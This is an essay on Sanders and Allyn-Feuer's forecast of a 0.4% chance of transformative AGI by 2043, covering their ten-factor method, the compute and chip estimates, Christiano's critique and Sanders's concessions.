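In 2018 Sanders doubted that AGI would arrive within 100 years, and in 2019 he doubted that research on existential risk from AI would bring much return. By June 2023 he thought AGI likely. He called AI safety important, tractable and neglected, and wrote that creating something potentially more powerful than humanity was "a scary, scary thing". In between he had joined OpenAI and begun using GPT-4, which he found was speeding up his programming, and either may have changed his mind.

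The 0.4% estimate alone doesn't show how far his views had moved. The 2043 paper also has an estimate for 2100, which Sanders gives as 41%, and ordinary AGI must be at least that likely by then. In 2023 he still doubted that cheap AI would be doing most kinds of work within 20 years.

### The contest

The AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays that might change the organisers' thinking about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants for either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability that AGI, if it came by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe.

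The contest's definition of AGI matches the paper's on tasks and cost, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added deployment, which the contest does not mention. They reasoned that the judges cared about existential risk, and that cost matters to such risk only if AI does ordinary work on a large scale. Their reading is defensible, but a judge who gave AGI a 45% chance may have had a looser standard in mind.

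*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 submissions, and the 2043 paper is not among them. Its length can't have helped, since it runs to more than 75 pages and Open Philanthropy had warned that entries over 5,000 words would be harder to engage with. Scepticism about timelines did not rule an entry out, as one of the two first prizes went to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow for arguing that financial markets do not expect advanced AI in the next 30 years. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament in which Sanders had taken part. Schukraft adds that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, so losing is weak evidence against the paper.

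### The ten factors

Ari Allyn-Feuer, Sanders's co-author, has a PhD in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan, where he used machine learning to study how the genome relates to cell function. By 2023 he had spent five years in the AI department of the drug company GSK, rising from engineer to director of AI product. He has no contest results comparable to Sanders's, but he cites public predictions, including one from January 2020 that the new coronavirus had a significant chance of becoming a pandemic and killing tens of millions. He chose these examples himself and admits that other predictions went less well.

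The paper uses cascading conditional probabilities. It lists the events that transformative AGI requires, estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones happen, and multiplies those probabilities together.

| Step, by 2043 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
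| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the pessimism is about technology. The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, while the five about society multiply to 38%.

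On algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at tasks that seemed much easier than AGI but remained unsolved after years of work: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Driverless taxis have since weakened the driving example, though they acknowledged in a footnote that self-driving cars could succeed commercially this decade.

The 40% estimate for fast learning is based on how long people take to learn by doing. A robot chef that improves its technique after each soufflé still has to wait for each one to bake. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s and needed 20 or 30 years of such practice to become a chemist or a lawyer, it would miss the 2043 deadline by decades. Simulations, recordings of people at work, or many robots pooling their experience might shorten the wait. Sanders later wrote that he was open to a higher figure than 40% and that his co-author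 was more negative.

In the robot step, if $10 of the $25 an hour pays for a robot body that lasts 20,000 hours, the body can cost up to $200,000. If robots were to do a tenth of the world's work, and four in five of those jobs needed a body, factories would have to make about 40 million bodies a year.

War and regulation are the largest of the social risks. The authors gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AGI, mostly because of Taiwan, where the leading AI chips are made. They thought such a war had a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war derails progress, so the table lists a 70% chance of avoiding this.

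### Chips and brains

Both authors are credited with the whole paper, so attributing parts of it to Sanders is mostly inference. The exception is a passage on whether anything will replace the transistor, which cites his dissertation and his expert opinion that no alternative is anywhere close to commercial use. According to the passage, he did his doctoral research at both Berkeley and Stanford, and Tsu-Jae King Liu, co-inventor of the FinFET transistor, tested his knowledge of transistors in his oral exams.

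Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a replacement at about 0.3%. They gave a 20% chance that someone would invent a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it would then be more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry could scale it up in time. Their favourite candidate was the tunnelling transistor. As support, they listed six past improvements to transistors and chipmaking, which took between 12 and 40 years to get from prototype to mass production. According to a footnote, "the author", very likely Sanders, chose the first six that came to mind.

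His training probably also shaped the third step, the cost of running an AGI. The calculation starts from the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passing a signal about once a second. Counting one operation per signal gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. The paper treats this as far too low. It multiplies the figure by about 1,000 because a real neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one, and by about 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second and computes even when it is silent. The result is 10²⁰ operations a second, and the paper uses a range of 10²⁰ to 10²¹.

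An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and Sanders and his co-author assumed a price of $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would take between 100,000 and a million chips, at a cost of $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to reach $2.50 to $25 an hour.

Sanders and his co-author expected hardware to supply one or two of the five orders of magnitude of improvement needed. Computation per dollar had risen about 2.1 times in the three years between Nvidia's A100 and H100. Fifteen more years at that pace would give a factor of about 38 and leave five years before 2043 to build the chips in quantity. Electricity was a harder problem, because at 10²¹ operations a second, power alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. They gave more efficient transistors less than a 1% chance of closing the gap, mainly because of the 60 millivolt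 limit from Sanders's doctorate.

Sanders seems to have done the chip half of this calculation and Allyn-Feuer the brain half. When a discussion on the forum turned to how the brain processes vision, Sanders said he was going "way outside my lane".

Software would have to supply the other three or four orders of magnitude by using far less computation than a brain. The authors had little evidence for how much it would need, so they divided the possibilities into ten bands, from 1/100,000 of a brain or less up to 100,000 brains or more, and gave each a 10% chance. They combined these with their odds for hardware, which were 50% for a tenfold gain, 40% for a hundredfold gain, 8% for more and 2% for none. The combinations that bring the cost clearly below $25 add up to about 16%, and roughly 10 of those 16 points come from the lowest band. So the smallest factor in the forecast depends more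 on a guess about software than on the physics Sanders knew best.

The fifth step, on chip factories, is close to his consulting work on semiconductor supply chains. In early 2023, by the paper's rough estimate, Nvidia's AI chips used about 20,000 silicon wafers a year. Transformative AGI might need from under 100,000 wafers in total to more than a billion. A new factory takes three to five years to build, and the lithography machines it needs come only from ASML, which had made only about 150 of its most advanced type by late 2022.

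The 2043 paper sets out seven levels of demand, treats them as equally likely, and estimates the odds of having enough wafers and enough electricity at each one. Averaged over all seven, the chance is 51% for wafers and 57% for electricity. Low demand for chips also means low demand for power, so the paper multiplies the two odds within each level before averaging, which gives a 46% chance of having enough of both. Multiplying the two averages would give only 29%. The paper's method is right here, but the most serious criticism of it is that the rest of the forecast doesn't do the same.

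### Paul Christiano's objection

That criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. He replied at length when Sanders posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and he is the critic who asked about Sanders's forecasting record.

Christiano argued that the ten factors trade off against one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a smarter AI can manage with a clumsier robot. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average by multiplying together each number's 1 in 2 chance of being above its own. The result, 1 in 32, is the chance that all five are above average. High numbers can make up for low ones in the sum, which has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its average.

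Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had conditioned each estimate on the success of the earlier steps, which made several of them far more optimistic. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help. In his example the numbers are independent, so the second still has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average when the first is, and the product is still 1 in 32. He wrote that a war or a chip shortage makes AGI harder, but that AGI can still arrive by 2043 even if some things go wrong.

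Christiano is right about the logic. Conditional probabilities account for how events influence each other, but they don't make a step necessary. Sanders partly answered this by saying that the 70% for war is the chance that war does not delay transformative AGI past 2043, so it already allows for wars that do no lasting harm. Christiano replied that war was then just one consideration that lengthens timelines, and that a fair list would also include some that shorten them.

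The objection doesn't apply to part of the paper. The 16% comes from a grid in which better software can make up for worse chips, and Christiano withdrew some of his criticism once he understood this. The strict definition also makes several steps close to necessary. AI that cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't meet it, however clever, and neither would AI that ran on too few chips to do much of the world's work.

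Even so, the conditioning is incomplete. In most of the cases that pass the cost test, AGI needs very little computation. By the paper's arithmetic, running enough AI to do a tenth of the world's work would then take between 300,000 and 3 million wafers. Yet the fifth step still gives three of its seven equal shares to needs of 100 million wafers or more. Training could push demand that high, but probably not in three cases out of seven. Replacing the 46% with 86%, the paper's figure for a million wafers, would raise the final result to 0.75%.

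Corrections of this size leave the forecast under 1%. Reaching the bottom of the judges' range takes much larger changes. If the first two steps were certain, nothing derailed progress, and the chance of low running costs were 36%, the product would be 9.9% with the robot and chip estimates unchanged. Anyone who accepts the list of steps will therefore get a low number, so it matters a great deal whether the list is right.

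### What Sanders conceded

Sanders suggested that the brain estimate might be too high, because a neuron's maximum firing rate might overstate how much information it carries and a smaller artificial network might be able to imitate it. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate a bit, and that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. An increase of 20 points would raise that probability from 16% to 36% and the overall forecast from 0.4% to 0.9%.

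Christiano also tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars. If driving takes 1% of a brain, the paper's figures imply that it needs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but he estimated that the computers in self-driving cars performed about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument and wrote that perhaps he should change his estimate, though he felt resistant to doing so. The cars of 2023 still learned more slowly than people and coped badly with unfamiliar places, and he thought those shortcomings might explain the difference. But he regretted that the paper didn't model how quickly AGI's computing needs would fall.

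Sanders made his largest concession to another commenter, who pointed out that the paper counts shocks that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up. The commenter proposed three accelerating shocks: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI development back on course, the forecast would rise to about 14%. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had given these scenarios no explicit probability, that including them would produce much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

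Five per cent each is generous, because a world decades behind schedule would need an enormous push. But even at 1% each, the total is about 3%, roughly eight times the published figure. Overlooking a single route to success, even an unlikely one, could make an estimate of 0.4% much too low. The paper makes a good case that transformative AGI by 2043 needs several difficult things to go well, but it does not justify confidence that the chance is below 1%.

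Sanders thought the deepest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Christiano expected automated research to shorten timelines radically. Sanders pointed out that OpenAI had about 400 employees, and that automating half their work would give it the output of 800, which he didn't consider path-breaking. Researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. OpenAI's agents have since taken over a good deal of that research work, much earlier than a forecast centred on the 2040s would suggest. The forecast depends just as heavily on whether they can also speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants.

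### Later dates and his job at OpenAI

Working at a lab that aims to build AGI is consistent with the forecast, because the forecast is about price and scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that they are so optimistic about AI that they are "investing our careers in it". Sanders considers AGI by 2043 much more likely than transformative AGI by then, and expects AI to create immense economic value before it meets the stricter standard for transformative AGI.

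Sanders also expects the odds to improve quickly after 2043. Asked about 2053, he offered 3%, a guess he made "without much thought". Ten more years would allow time to build factories, make algorithms more efficient, collect training data and recover from setbacks. He pictures the probability as an S-shaped curve that starts very low, rises steeply and then levels off. It levels off because a long wait would suggest that some ingredient was still missing. Twenty years felt short to him, but he was much more open to forty.

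There is no known revised estimate from Sanders from 2024 to 2026. The comments at the top of his forum profile include several replies from the 2023 discussion of the paper but no newer figures. In another comment there, he wrote that he thought he would stop posting for a while.
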